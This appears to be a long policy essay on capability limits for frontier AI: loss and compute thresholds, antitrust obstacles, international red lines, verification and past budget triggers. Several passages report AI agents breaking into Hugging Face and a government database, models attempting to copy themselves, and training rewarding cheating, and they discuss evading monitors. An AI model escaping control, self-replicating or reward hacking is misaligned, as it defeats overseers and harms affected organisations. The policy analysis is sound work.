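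It is much less clear where on the scale to put the limit. Mowshowitz also quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who said that nobody had predicted which capabilities would appear at which score. Laboratories that agreed on a limit of 0.70 would know when they had reached it, but they would not know what a model at 0.71 could do.

### Kaplan's reply

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). In it, he welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's loss curve. He called loss an excellent research tool but saw three drawbacks in using it as a limit.

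The first is that loss misses much of what makes models capable. Developers train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict a huge amount of text, and loss measures how well it does so. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks such as solving problems or writing code, and the developer rewards successful attempts. The second stage can make a model much more capable without improving its pretraining loss.

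Kaplan illustrated this with OpenAI's own models. The Chinese news site 凤凰网科技, in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives most of his figures, which combine loss with Anthropic's scores for overall capability:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About the same as o1 and o3 | 127 |
| o1 | About the same as GPT-4o | 142.5 |
| o3 | About the same as GPT-4o | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | Lower, so better | 137 |

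A limit on loss set just beyond o3 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which was more capable. Mowshowitz points out that two of OpenAI's main models, GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, had similar scores although they came almost three years apart. This suggests that if laboratories had agreed in 2023 to go only slightly beyond GPT-4, they could have developed reasoning models for nearly three years without reaching the limit.

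Pachocki proposed using loss together with other measurements, so this objection is decisive only against a limit on loss alone. A combined limit would still have to rely heavily on the other measurements.

Kaplan's second objection is that developers could game the measure. With almost no effort, they could change how they train a model so that its loss looks worse without making the model weaker. Scores also depend on how each company divides text into tokens, which can be words or pieces of words, and this choice has nothing to do with ability. In the example above, the model gave a three-word passage a total probability of 1/64, for a perplexity of 4. If another company's system splits the same passage into six tokens and its model gives it the same total probability, that model's perplexity is 2, although the two models predicted the passage equally well.

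Dividing by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix that problem. Laboratories would also need a shared set of test passages that none of them had trained on, and somebody independent to keep it secret. Even then, a developer could worsen its model's score by training it on text unlike the test passages, without necessarily making the model less useful.

The third objection is that a limit on pretraining alone will lead companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks may carry a greater risk of producing models that behave in ways people don't intend. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for this stage, and it has evidence that faulty ones contributed to some recent incidents. If an environment rewards cheating, a model may learn to cheat. According to Lorica, Anthropic also warns in its reply that companies could spend the time below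 a limit finding better ways to train. Capabilities might then jump when the limit rose.

Kaplan would track three more things alongside loss: how capable a model is after all its training, how well it can evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. These are more directly related to the danger than loss is, but harder to measure, as METR found when it tried to estimate that speedup at Anthropic. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests some simpler figures, including how much of the company's research AI performs and how the company divides its computing power.

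Dario Amodei would limit the rate of AI progress as well as its level. *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) examines his principles for legislation, which include a speed limit. The limit is intended to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better successors with little or no human involvement. It would need an agreed measure of speed, so it would run into the same difficulty.

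### The 10^26 line

Kaplan also disclosed that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, which matters for laws already in force. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, quotes the further detail that "in many cases they used considerably less". The count includes reinforcement learning, and some of these models advanced the frontier.

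California's SB 53 applies a threshold of 10^26 training operations, as does the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938), which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025. The Senate bill would require developers of models above the threshold to take part in a federal testing programme before deploying them. Had it been law in 2026, most of that year's Claude models would have been exempt, regardless of how they would have performed in the tests.

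The strongest models may still be above the compute threshold. A commenter replying to backslashN pointed out that "most" leaves room for Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models to have used more compute. A law that covers a company's best model is worth having, and under SB 53 one such model is enough to make its developer a frontier developer. But duties that apply model by model would miss the company's other models, and a model just below the threshold can be more dangerous than last year's model just above it.

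Anthropic's Sam McCandlish drew a similar conclusion. According to another Chinese report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he said that relying on this threshold alone had left the Hugging Face breach outside regulation. Anthropic had called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10^25. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because he thinks it trains its models more efficiently. If he is right, the higher threshold favours developers that get the most capability from each operation.

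Developers themselves may not have expected this. In early 2025, Anthropic told the business professor Ethan Mollick that its Sonnet 3.7 was not a 10^26 model but that future models would be much bigger, according to Mollick, as quoted by the blogger Willison (2025). The later models may well have been much bigger, but most of those released in 2026 were still below the 10^26 threshold.

A trigger can be precise and still apply to the wrong models. A count of training operations is about as precise as a trigger can be, because two auditors with the same records should agree on whether a model took more than 10^26 operations to train, whereas they might disagree on whether it is a "superintelligence". But the count measures the computation a developer used, while the danger comes from what the model can do, and the relationship between the two changes whenever training methods improve. Perplexity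 has a similar defect, since it measures exactly how well a model predicts text but not what the model learns in later training.

### Who updates the number?

The usual reply is that Congress or an agency could update the threshold, for example by lowering it from 10^26 to 10^25, above which the European Union's AI Act already presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk.

If training methods become three times as efficient every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations today would take only 10^25 after about 25 months. Lowering the threshold tenfold would therefore offset about two years of these gains. If AI doubles the pace of improvement, so that methods become nine times as efficient every year, it would offset less than 13 months. A legislature that needs a year to pass an amendment would always be catching up, so an agency would need the power to update the threshold.

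An agency that can lower a threshold when models become more efficient can also raise it when companies complain, and both changes will look like technical corrections. This problem is worse for OpenAI's limits, which are supposed to rise. A laboratory that wants to pass one only has to persuade the other laboratories that its safeguards are sufficient, and they may be easy to persuade if they are about to reach the same limit.

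Congress could let an agency tighten a threshold alone but require a congressional vote to loosen it. This works well for a few years. Eventually, though, computing becomes so cheap that students and small companies use more than 10^25 operations to train models that everyone knows are harmless, and the threshold ought to go up. If Congress doesn't raise it, the law will cover thousands of models and the agency will have no time for the dangerous ones.

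Limits that are meant to rise need different protection than fixed ones. Laboratories could write down in advance what evidence would justify each increase, for example that monitors catch 99 percent of planted attempts to evade them, and have an outside body judge the results. They could also agree that an increase lapses after six months unless the evidence still holds for newer models. Stopping would then remain the default when the evidence is in doubt, even after an increase has been approved.

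### Can competitors agree to stop?

Altman and Brockman want shared rules so that careful laboratories don't fall behind. But these laboratories are competitors, and Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A promise among them not to sell a better product before a certain point looks a lot like such an agreement.

Good intentions are a weak defence in antitrust cases. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), the society had barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Supreme Court refused to consider whether competition was bad for safety, reasoning that Congress had already decided in favour of competition. A laboratory that defended a joint pause by saying competition makes AI dangerous would make a very similar argument.

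A narrower agreement, to test models in the same way or to meet the same security standard before release, could probably survive an antitrust challenge. Competitors in many industries write safety standards together, and courts usually weigh the benefits of such standards against the harm to competition. A fixed limit on model capability is much closer to a limit on output, which courts treat more strictly.

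Whether the laboratories would be making an agreement depends partly on how the proposal is worded. Kaplan describes Pachocki's idea as one in which laboratories "individually" adopt common limits, and a company that decides on its own to stop has not made an agreement with anyone. Altman, however, hoped that the field would agree on the limits. A court may infer an agreement even without a signed document if competitors discuss a limit, announce it within weeks of each other and would each have lost money by adopting it alone.

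A laboratory can legally stop alone, but doing so is expensive, and Anthropic has already said that it won't commit to it. Promising to stop if the others do is much cheaper, but antitrust lawyers worry about that kind of arrangement.

Government encouragement may not protect laboratories from antitrust claims. Altman says laboratories have already agreed, under an accord with the White House, to establish safety standards and best practices. But in *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), the Supreme Court held that oil companies accused of fixing prices could not rely on officials' knowledge or tacit approval, because Congress had not authorised the scheme. The Justice Department can tell companies that it doesn't intend to challenge a particular agreement, but their customers can still sue for three times their losses.

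Congress could pass a narrow antitrust exemption for agreements on safety limits, perhaps requiring the laboratories to publish the terms and accept outside supervision. Without those conditions, an exemption could help the largest companies set a limit just above their own models and keep smaller rivals from overtaking them. Congress could also impose the ceiling itself. Companies that stopped because a statute required it would not be conspiring, and the Sherman Act doesn't prevent competitors from lobbying together for such a law.

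## International red lines for AI

A ceiling that Congress imposed would bind American developers and leave Chinese ones free to continue. Governments could close that gap by agreeing on red lines together, but so far scientists have done more than governments to write such lines down. In March 2024, Chinese and Western researchers met in Beijing as the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) and proposed five. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) applies them to every AI system, whoever builds it:

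| Red line | What no AI system should do or be able to do | Ability or act |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomous replication or improvement | Be able to "copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance", whether by making exact copies or by creating new systems "of similar or greater abilities" | Ability |
| Power seeking | "Take actions to unduly increase its power and influence" | Act |
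| Assisting weapon development | "Substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction", or breach the conventions on biological and chemical weapons | An effect on what people can do, and an act |
| Cyberattacks | Have the ability to "autonomously execute cyberattacks resulting in serious financial losses or equivalent harm" | Ability |
| Deception | Be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross the other four lines | Ability |

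The scientists called the list incomplete and added a plan for enforcing it. Governments would register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds. An international audit would compare each country's rules with a common standard, and a country that fell short would lose access to global markets. Developers would bear the burden of proof, as they would under a capability ceiling, and would have to show convincingly that their systems would not cross a line. The scientists wanted tests for each line to be ready before any system came close to it.

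### A deadline without a list

Eighteen months later, two nonprofits, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, launched the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* during the UN General Assembly. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". More than 200 people had signed at the launch, according to eWeek's *200 Experts Demand Global AI Red Lines by 2026*, and the total later passed 300. The signatories include 15 winners of a Nobel Prize or Turing Award and 11 former heads of state and ministers. Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Anthropic's head of information security also signed, as did Lord Clement-Jones and Baroness Kidron, who later proposed a shutdown power in the House of Lords. More than 90 organisations support the call, including the Chinese developer Z.ai.

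The organisers deliberately did not fix a list of red lines, leaving the definitions to talks between scientists and diplomats. Their examples include uses of AI, such as mass surveillance or giving it the authority to launch nuclear weapons, and capabilities of AI systems, such as replicating without authorisation.

This choice helped to attract signatures, because people worried about chatbots manipulating children could sign alongside people worried about human extinction. It also left the hardest work to negotiators, who had about fifteen months. The organisers' own timetable was less ambitious than their demand, because even if everything had gone to plan, treaty talks would only have been starting at the end of 2026. States would first endorse some initial lines at the AI summit in India in February 2026, then settle on a fuller set in Geneva in July. By December, they would pass a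 UN resolution inviting negotiations or issue a ministerial statement launching them.

The campaign has involved diplomats from more than twenty countries and held six workshops in six months. The organisers report that the same six subjects came up at every workshop: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, hacking, autonomous weapons, mass manipulation and children's safety. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) describes a larger meeting that built on the campaign, held in London in December 2025 with more than 140 participants. People who attend a workshop on red lines probably already think AI needs them, so their agreement on subjects is weak evidence that governments will agree on limits.

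### What states have agreed

By early December 2026, states had not agreed on anything close to what the Global Call demanded. On November 24, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the Security Council that countries still needed to agree on common baselines for frontier systems and common ways to verify risks, according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported his new deadline, which falls almost a year after the Global Call's.

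Some narrower agreements exist. In 2021, all 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's culture and science agency, adopted a non-binding recommendation against using AI for social scoring and mass surveillance. In 2024, the American and Chinese presidents agreed that humans, not AI, should control the use of nuclear weapons. The same year, the Council of Europe opened a binding treaty on AI for signature. It requires the countries that join to keep their use of AI compatible with human rights, but doesn't limit models' capabilities.

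Governments have also held AI summits at Bletchley Park, Seoul, Paris and Delhi. The Seoul summit came closest to producing thresholds, but companies rather than governments made the promises there, and each company was to set its own thresholds. The Global Call's organisers had hoped that states would endorse red lines in Delhi. In their account of the following months, they mention a workshop held during the summit but no endorsement.

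The UN now has an independent scientific panel that provides every country with the same evidence, and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance in which every country has a say. Interest has grown quickly. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) notes that 128 of 194 speeches in the General Assembly's main debate in September 2026 mentioned AI, compared with five four years earlier.

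That same week, on September 23, France convened the Security Council's first meeting specifically about the safety of increasingly capable AI. Sam Altman of OpenAI told the Council that "we could lose control of the future to AI". According to *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council* (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026), Dario Amodei of Anthropic asked countries to agree that AI must not build biological weapons, to work out how to verify what models can do, and to set common standards for testing. The first request is a red line, and applying it would require the other two. Anthropic had said it wouldn't commit to holding back alone, so it had an obvious interest in rules that would hold everyone back.

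Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said the Council could not ignore the executives "because they are right", and promised to put the control of AI at the centre of Britain's G20 presidency in 2027. The White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, replied that worries about control were no reason to constrain AI with a new global structure. China took the opposite position from the United States. It had proposed an international institution for AI in July 2025, the first major power to do so, according to the international law blog Völkerrechtsblog.

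A week before the Council met, Koh and Walton (2026) argued in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders’ Wakeup Call* that the executives' warnings required urgent international legal efforts. The meeting brought those warnings to a larger audience but produced no law.

China and the United States, the two leading AI powers, did reach a smaller agreement later that week at a summit in Washington. *China and the US agree* (Wu, 2026) reported that they would set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents and hold talks in November. The White House statement, quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), refers to "SI", for superintelligence, because President Trump dislikes the term AI. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reported that the channel would cover serious incidents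 involving either country's models. As of November 17, neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

Talks on autonomous weapons have run much longer, with no better results. In November, Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026) reported that Russia was holding up the negotiations. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported that they ended with an agreement to keep talking but no firm commitment.

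Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically possible only in a crisis, when the consequences of doing nothing are too great to ignore. Events that year partly support this. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, the UN's scientific panel published an account of the breach, and AI safety reached the Security Council within about two months. But the breach did not change American policy on global rules. If a much worse incident did, governments would need a text they could sign within days, so diplomats would have to draft it beforehand.

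### A prohibition is only half a commitment

A red line such as "no AI system may copy itself without human approval" is a prohibition. It defines what developers should avoid, but doesn't require any government to act if a system copies itself anyway. A triggered duty requires each party to do Y if a party finds that X has happened. The World Health Organization's smallpox rule is a pure example, because it requires any country that finds a case to report it, without forbidding smallpox itself.

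Most published red lines for AI contain only the prohibition:

| Line or agreement | What it forbids, or what triggers it | What must happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Beijing statement, 2024 | The five abilities and acts listed above | Not stated |
| UNESCO recommendation, 2021 | Social scoring and mass surveillance | Not stated |
| US–China understanding, 2024 | AI control over the use of nuclear weapons | Not stated |
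| Universal Guidelines for AI, 2018 | Loss of meaningful human control | Somebody must shut the system down |
| US–China incident channel, 2026 | A serious AI incident, not publicly defined | One government can warn the other |

The Universal Guidelines, which experts and civil society groups wrote, come closest to a complete commitment, but states never adopted them. The Beijing statement defines red lines but provides no response when a developer crosses one, because its market penalty would apply to countries with inadequate rules. The incident channel provides for a response but has no public definition of what would trigger it.

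To complete the red line on self-replication, negotiators might add that a party must warn every other party within 24 hours if it finds that a model has copied itself onto computers outside its developer's control. The developer's home country would then suspend the model, and every party would order its data centres to search for copies and delete them. The suspension would end when an independent laboratory confirmed that the developer had fixed the weakness. Governments could object to any of these requirements, which helps explain why the published red lines leave them out.

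A bare prohibition can still be useful. The Global Call's organisers credit the UN's non-binding 2005 declaration on human cloning with establishing an important norm. But human cloning was never a large industry, and governments gave up little by condemning it. A norm is likely to be much weaker against companies that earn billions from the technology it restricts.

Some proposals do include a trigger and a response. *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* calls for a conditional treaty that would restrict development only if models came too close to being able to pose global threats. A network of national AI safety institutes, expanded to include China's, would judge when that had happened. *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk based on work by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, proposes an immediate ban on large-scale training.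 An international body would monitor compliance, and possible penalties range from sanctions to destroying a violator's infrastructure.

### Self-replication without approval

The Beijing red line on self-copying covers what a system is able to do, so a developer could cross it even if its model had never tried to copy itself. But that ability depends partly on the model's surroundings. A model's weights are stored as a large file, and an agent that can use a command line can copy any file it can access. The same model might therefore cross the line at a careless company but not at one that secures its weights. A usable test would have to specify the conditions. For example, testers could give the model its own weights and a small budget, then see whether it could rent a machine and get a working copy running on it.

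Another problem is that the words "approval and assistance", read literally, forbid a system that could copy itself without help, even if a person had given permission. Developers already offer agents that start more copies of the same model to divide up a task. Negotiators would probably want to exempt this practice, since the copies stay on the developer's own servers.

The line also covers self-improvement, which is becoming the more pressing part. METR's findings at Anthropic suggest that AI is already speeding up the development of its own successors. People still approve each new model but do less and less of the work. The Beijing statement doesn't specify how much human assistance is enough. The Global Call's version requires only human "authorization", so a company could comply by having someone sign a form.

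The developer is usually best placed to notice unauthorised copying, because its logs record who reads the weights. A cloud company might notice a strange customer. Foreign governments would probably learn of the copying only if the developer told them or a copy of the model turned up on their own networks. In July, OpenAI's monitoring tool raised an alert more than three weeks before the public heard about the escape.

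Judged by ability alone, current systems with access to their own weights have probably crossed the line. Researchers have caught models trying to copy themselves, and the agents in the July breach could get out of a closed environment and into other companies' computers. It is much less certain whether a copy could survive for months, paying for its own computing while people tried to find it. The Global Call cites expert forecasts, collected by Google DeepMind in 2024, that AI might be able to replicate and spread on the internet as early as late 2025, with a median forecast of 2027.

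### Help with weapons of mass destruction

The Beijing statement's red line on weapons depends on how much a model adds to people's abilities, but the statement doesn't specify whose abilities count, what tools they already have or how large an increase is "substantial". The same gaps make company thresholds hard to compare. This part of the line also covers only the design of weapons, so it would not apply to a model that helped a novice grow a known pathogen. Such a model would cross the line only under the second part, which forbids AI systems to violate the biological or chemical weapons convention. Those conventions bind governments, so it is unclear what a violation by an AI system would be.

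The Global Call's example is broader than the Beijing wording because it would forbid systems that "facilitate" the development of such weapons, which might include a good chemistry tutor. But it is narrower in that it forbids only deploying them, so a developer could build such a model without releasing it. The Beijing wording may leave the same gap, since a model that nobody can use arguably increases nobody's ability unless it is stolen.

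Outsiders would struggle to tell whether a red line has been crossed, because developers run most of the tests themselves and detailed results could serve as instructions for a terrorist. Only governments with secret knowledge can judge whether a model's answers about nuclear weapons are right, and they won't share that knowledge. Chemical weapons may be the easiest place to start, because the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons already has inspectors and, according to the Global Call, began listing possible misuses of AI in March 2026.

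Current models may have crossed this line, but the evidence is inconclusive. The Global Call's organisers report that in 2025 Anthropic rated the biological risk from its newest models as medium, and OpenAI rated its own as high. Anthropic's later research did not settle how large the danger was. Many models have probably crossed the line already if it is worded as "facilitate". If the wording is "substantially increase", two honest governments could disagree about whether the same trial shows that a model has crossed it.

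The case is clearer for cyberattacks. On the day the Security Council met, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had got into a government database of health statistics. Systems that can do this, or break into Hugging Face, can probably also cause serious financial losses without human help, which is enough to cross the Beijing line. No government had to respond, because none had agreed to act if the line was crossed.

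### What would states have to show each other?

*Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026) works through a demanding example, an agreement between the United States and China on large training runs. Each country would declare in advance any run above a compute threshold, and undeclared runs would be forbidden. Laboratories, cloud companies and the operators of large computing clusters would keep records that nobody could secretly alter. A technical secretariat controlled by both governments would compare the records with inventories of chips and request access if it found a discrepancy. The agreement would give each side a warning but would not limit how capable a model could be.

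Computing is sensible to monitor because it is physical. Thousands of advanced chips need a building, cooling and a great deal of electricity. Martin and Kelly's *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (2026) is similarly optimistic, arguing that states can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited. This approach would suit rules about process, such as declaring a training run or guarding model weights, better than the Beijing lines, most of which concern what the finished system can do.

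Daley worries more about what else inspectors would learn. Arms control works best for objects like missile silos, which are large, fixed and used for nothing else. A fermenter can make beer, vaccines or biological weapons, and inspecting it may expose trade secrets, which is one reason the Biological Weapons Convention still has no standing inspectorate. A data centre falls between the two. Records that prove a training run was small enough could also reveal how fast a country can mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and how a laboratory organises its work.

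Better AI tools help an inspector spot a forbidden run, but they also help a spy draw conclusions from innocent records, including records collected years earlier. A government that fears this will share less. The other side then becomes less certain that the government is complying and asks for more access, which makes the government more fearful. Daley proposes "filterability", meaning that the monitoring system should separate proof of compliance from everything else, and that the inspected country should be able to check what the system collected and kept. He concedes that nobody knows whether this would work against a determined state.

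Governments must also decide how much doubt about compliance they can accept. In early 1963, the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States asked for seven. Inspections mattered because seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but no seismologist had calculated either number. The talks on a complete ban failed, and the treaty signed later that year left out underground tests. Opponents of a complete ban had pointed out that a country could muffle an explosion by setting it off in a huge cavity, which was possible but difficult. Opponents of an AI treaty will be able to point to similar ways of evading it, such as splitting one training run among many small data centres.

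Evidence also has to arrive in time for governments to act. Under a hypothetical treaty, the secretariat receives records every 30 days, takes 10 days to check them and 20 to arrange a visit, and governments take another 15 days to decide. In the worst case, they decide on day 75 of a 90-day training run, 15 days before it ends. A developer that used twice as many chips could finish the same run in 45 days and copy the model many times in the month before the decision. Daley therefore wants monitoring throughout training and a fast procedure for challenging a suspicious run.

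### Who declares a breach, and who can stop them?

Somebody has to turn the evidence into a finding, and each arrangement has a weakness:

| Who declares the breach | Can the accused country block it? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Any country alone | No | Rivals can make false accusations |
| All countries together | Yes | They may never declare a breach |
| A majority | Only with enough allies | Votes may follow alliances |
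| A technical body | Not directly, but it can withhold evidence | Governments may ignore the finding |

The Security Council would be a poor choice to decide whether a red line has been crossed, because each of its five permanent members has a veto, and they include the United States and China, where most frontier models are built. In a treaty between only those two countries, a majority vote would require both to agree, so they must either let a neutral body decide or leave each country free to act on its own judgement.

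Negotiators can avoid a veto by having a response take effect unless the parties vote to stop it. The Iran nuclear deal used a version of this for sanctions. For AI, the technical body's finding could automatically lead to extra inspections, while heavier penalties would need a vote. A country that expected to be accused would find it harder to block the inspections, and the parties would have better evidence when they voted on penalties.

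The severity of a threatened response affects whether other governments believe it. Daley suggests graduated consequences, such as closer inspection or suspending access to each other's markets. A threat to destroy data centres is much more frightening, but carrying it out against a country with nuclear weapons could start a war. The accused government knows this and may doubt the threat, so time inconsistency makes the harshest penalty one of the least dependable. Smaller penalties are easier to carry out, though a country might accept a few months of lost trade in exchange for a decisive lead in AI.

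A group of smaller countries could agree to a treaty without the major powers. The Global Call's organisers point to the 1997 Mine Ban Treaty, which took effect even though the largest military powers refused to join. An AI treaty of this kind would leave out most frontier developers. Its members could still require any model sold in their countries to meet the treaty's terms, as the Beijing scientists suggested. A large enough group would have some influence over companies that wanted to sell there.

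### Would rivals cheat?

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, oppose all limits on AI. The National Institute for Public Policy, which published their paper, compares the danger of limits to Germany's conduct under the Treaty of Versailles and the Soviet Union's under nuclear agreements. It argues that China is behind in foundation models and advanced hardware, so China would gain if everyone else slowed down while it tried to speed up. The institute also thinks counting and capping makes sense for weapons but not for AI, which is useful throughout an economy.

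Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, reach the opposite conclusion, that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. Who is right depends on what a country expects to gain by racing while its rival holds back. These invented scores show how good each outcome is for one country:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
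| Hold back | 4 | 0 |
| Race | 3 | 1 |

Here, a country does best by matching its rival. If it thinks the rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* and racing is worth 3*p* + (1 − *p*). Holding back is better when *p* is above one half, so the main obstacle is mistrust, which inspections can reduce.

Suppose that racing alone would give a country a lasting monopoly, worth 6 instead of 3. Racing is then better whatever the rival does, so trust doesn't help, but inspections might. If they catch a cheat in time with probability *q*, and the rival then starts racing too, cheating is worth *q* + 6(1 − *q*). This is less than 4 once *q* is above 40 percent, so a treaty can work with quite imperfect inspections if they are fast enough. But if the monopoly is worth 20, inspections must catch more than 84 percent of cheats in time. This supports Daley's warning that a leader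 who expects a small advantage to become permanent has little reason to join.

The objection also applies much more strongly to some lines than to others. A government gains nothing when an AI system escapes its developers or a chatbot helps terrorists make a virus, so it has little reason to cheat on those lines except to save money or time. But governments want hacking tools and autonomous weapons, which may be why the weapons talks have gone so badly.

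*Treaty-Following AI* proposes that states build AI agents that carry out instructions except where doing so would breach a designated treaty. A government that relied on such agents would find it harder to cheat, because they would not help it do so. But other countries would need to verify that it used these agents and had no others, which may be no easier than inspecting its data centres.

### Do vague lines settle anything?

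A fair criticism of the Global Call is that its 300 signatories did not agree on any specific red line. The organisers reply that states have to negotiate the exact wording. Their reply has some merit, because setting definitions in the campaign itself might have lost it many signatories and still not persuaded a government.

The talks on autonomous weapons show how much can remain unsettled after countries agree on an outline. *Artificial intelligence and international security*, a yearbook chapter from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), reports growing support for a two-tier structure. Countries would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully and limit all the others, but they disagree about which weapons to prohibit.

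It would be better to use the preparatory period to have several countries' testing institutes apply a draft line to the same models. If British, Chinese and American testers disagreed about whether a model crossed the line, the negotiators would know which words to change. Daley recommends similar joint testing of monitoring tools before governments commit to positions. His precedent is the group of scientists who worked on detecting nuclear tests for two decades before their ideas became part of the test ban treaty, though AI negotiators would need results much sooner.

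### Building up to the line and around it

A fixed line may also encourage companies to build up to it. Many drivers treat a speed limit as a target, and a developer could likewise treat everything short of self-replication as approved. This is more dangerous with AI because nobody can accurately measure how close a model is to the line. A model that narrowly fails to replicate itself in a test may succeed next month with better tools.

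Negotiators could set a second line below the red line. A developer whose model completed half the steps needed to replicate itself would have to notify the treaty's technical body and tighten its security, and one whose model completed all of them would have to stop. Negotiators could also adopt the Beijing statement's burden of proof, so that a company near the red line had to show it had not crossed it. This would be harder to show the closer a company came, which would give companies a reason to stay further away. They would still build up to the lower line, but they would have a margin for error before the red line.

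Shoker and Dorsey (2026) argue in *Testing the Limits* that AI companies' own red lines on military use set "a remarkably low bar" because they focus on extreme cases such as fully autonomous weapons. A company that refuses to build those may look responsible while it supplies software that picks targets for a human to approve in seconds. States could use a short international list in the same way, answering every complaint about surveillance or faulty targeting by saying they have crossed no red line.

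A treaty can state that its list is incomplete and that other laws still apply, but this may not change how governments talk about it. The two-tier structure for weapons offers better protection, because weapons that are not banned still have to meet requirements. The European Union's AI Act similarly has a short list of banned uses and a much longer set of duties for other systems. For frontier AI, states could combine a few prohibitions with a general duty to test models and report incidents, so that somebody would at least notice an unlisted danger.

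## Budget rules, Syria and Iran: what happened when earlier triggers were reached

Few AI triggers have been reached, and most published red lines for AI don't specify a response that could be tested. Four older commitments offer better evidence, because in each the trigger was reached and somebody had to decide whether to carry out a painful response. They are America's deficit targets, the European Union's budget limits, President Barack Obama's warning to Syria about chemical weapons, and the "snapback" of sanctions in the Iran nuclear deal.

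### America's deficit targets

The US federal deficit reached $212 billion in 1985, or 5.1 percent of GDP, and Congress and President Ronald Reagan could not agree on how to reduce it. That December they enacted the Gramm-Rudman-Hollings Act. As the Congressional Research Service's *Statutory Budget Controls in Effect Between 1985 and 2002* (2011) explains, the act set a maximum deficit for each year, falling from $171.9 billion in fiscal 1986 to zero in 1991. If the estimated deficit was too far above the maximum, the president had to order a "sequester", automatic spending cuts large enough to remove the excess. Half would come from defence and half from other programmes.

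Senator Phil Gramm later testified that "it was never the objective of Gramm-Rudman to trigger the sequester". He wanted the threat of cuts to force a compromise. But Congress exempted Social Security, Medicaid, food stamps and many other programmes, so supporters of those programmes had less reason to compromise, and any cuts would fall harder on everything else.

The trigger was an estimate of the deficit. Congress's budget office and the president's each forecast it. The Comptroller General, who heads what is now the Government Accountability Office, then reviewed their figures and reported how much to cut. The president had to issue an order that matched the report.

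Members of Congress and a union of federal employees challenged this arrangement in *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), and the US Supreme Court ruled for them by seven votes to two. The Comptroller General was carrying out the law, which is the executive's job, yet only Congress could remove him. An official who answers to Congress therefore could not tell the president what to cut. Under this ruling, Congress could ask its own auditors to test AI models and publish the results, but could not let their finding compel the president to order a shutdown.

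Congress had expected the challenge and had written a backup into the act. A joint committee would turn the estimates into a resolution, and the cuts would take effect if both chambers passed it and the president signed it. They did so within weeks of the ruling, which preserved that year's $11.7 billion in cuts. But the cuts now depended on a vote, so they were no longer automatic. In 1987, when the estimates implied cuts of about $45 billion, the House and Senate put off voting and rewrote the law.

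The new version gave the trigger to the director of the president's own budget office, which solved the constitutional problem. It also moved the balanced budget from 1991 to 1993 and raised the targets in between. The Congressional Research Service's *Sequestration Procedures Under the 1985 Balanced Budget Act*, from 2001, records what happened each year (in billions of dollars):

| Fiscal year | Target set in 1985 | Target after 1987 | Estimate that decided on cuts | Actual deficit |
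|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | 171.9 | | 220.5 | 221.2 |
| 1987 | 144 | | 151 | about 149 |
| 1988 | 108 | 144 | 164 | 155.1 |
| 1989 | 72 | 136 | 145.5 | about 153 |
| 1990 | 36 | 100 | 116.1 | 220.4 |

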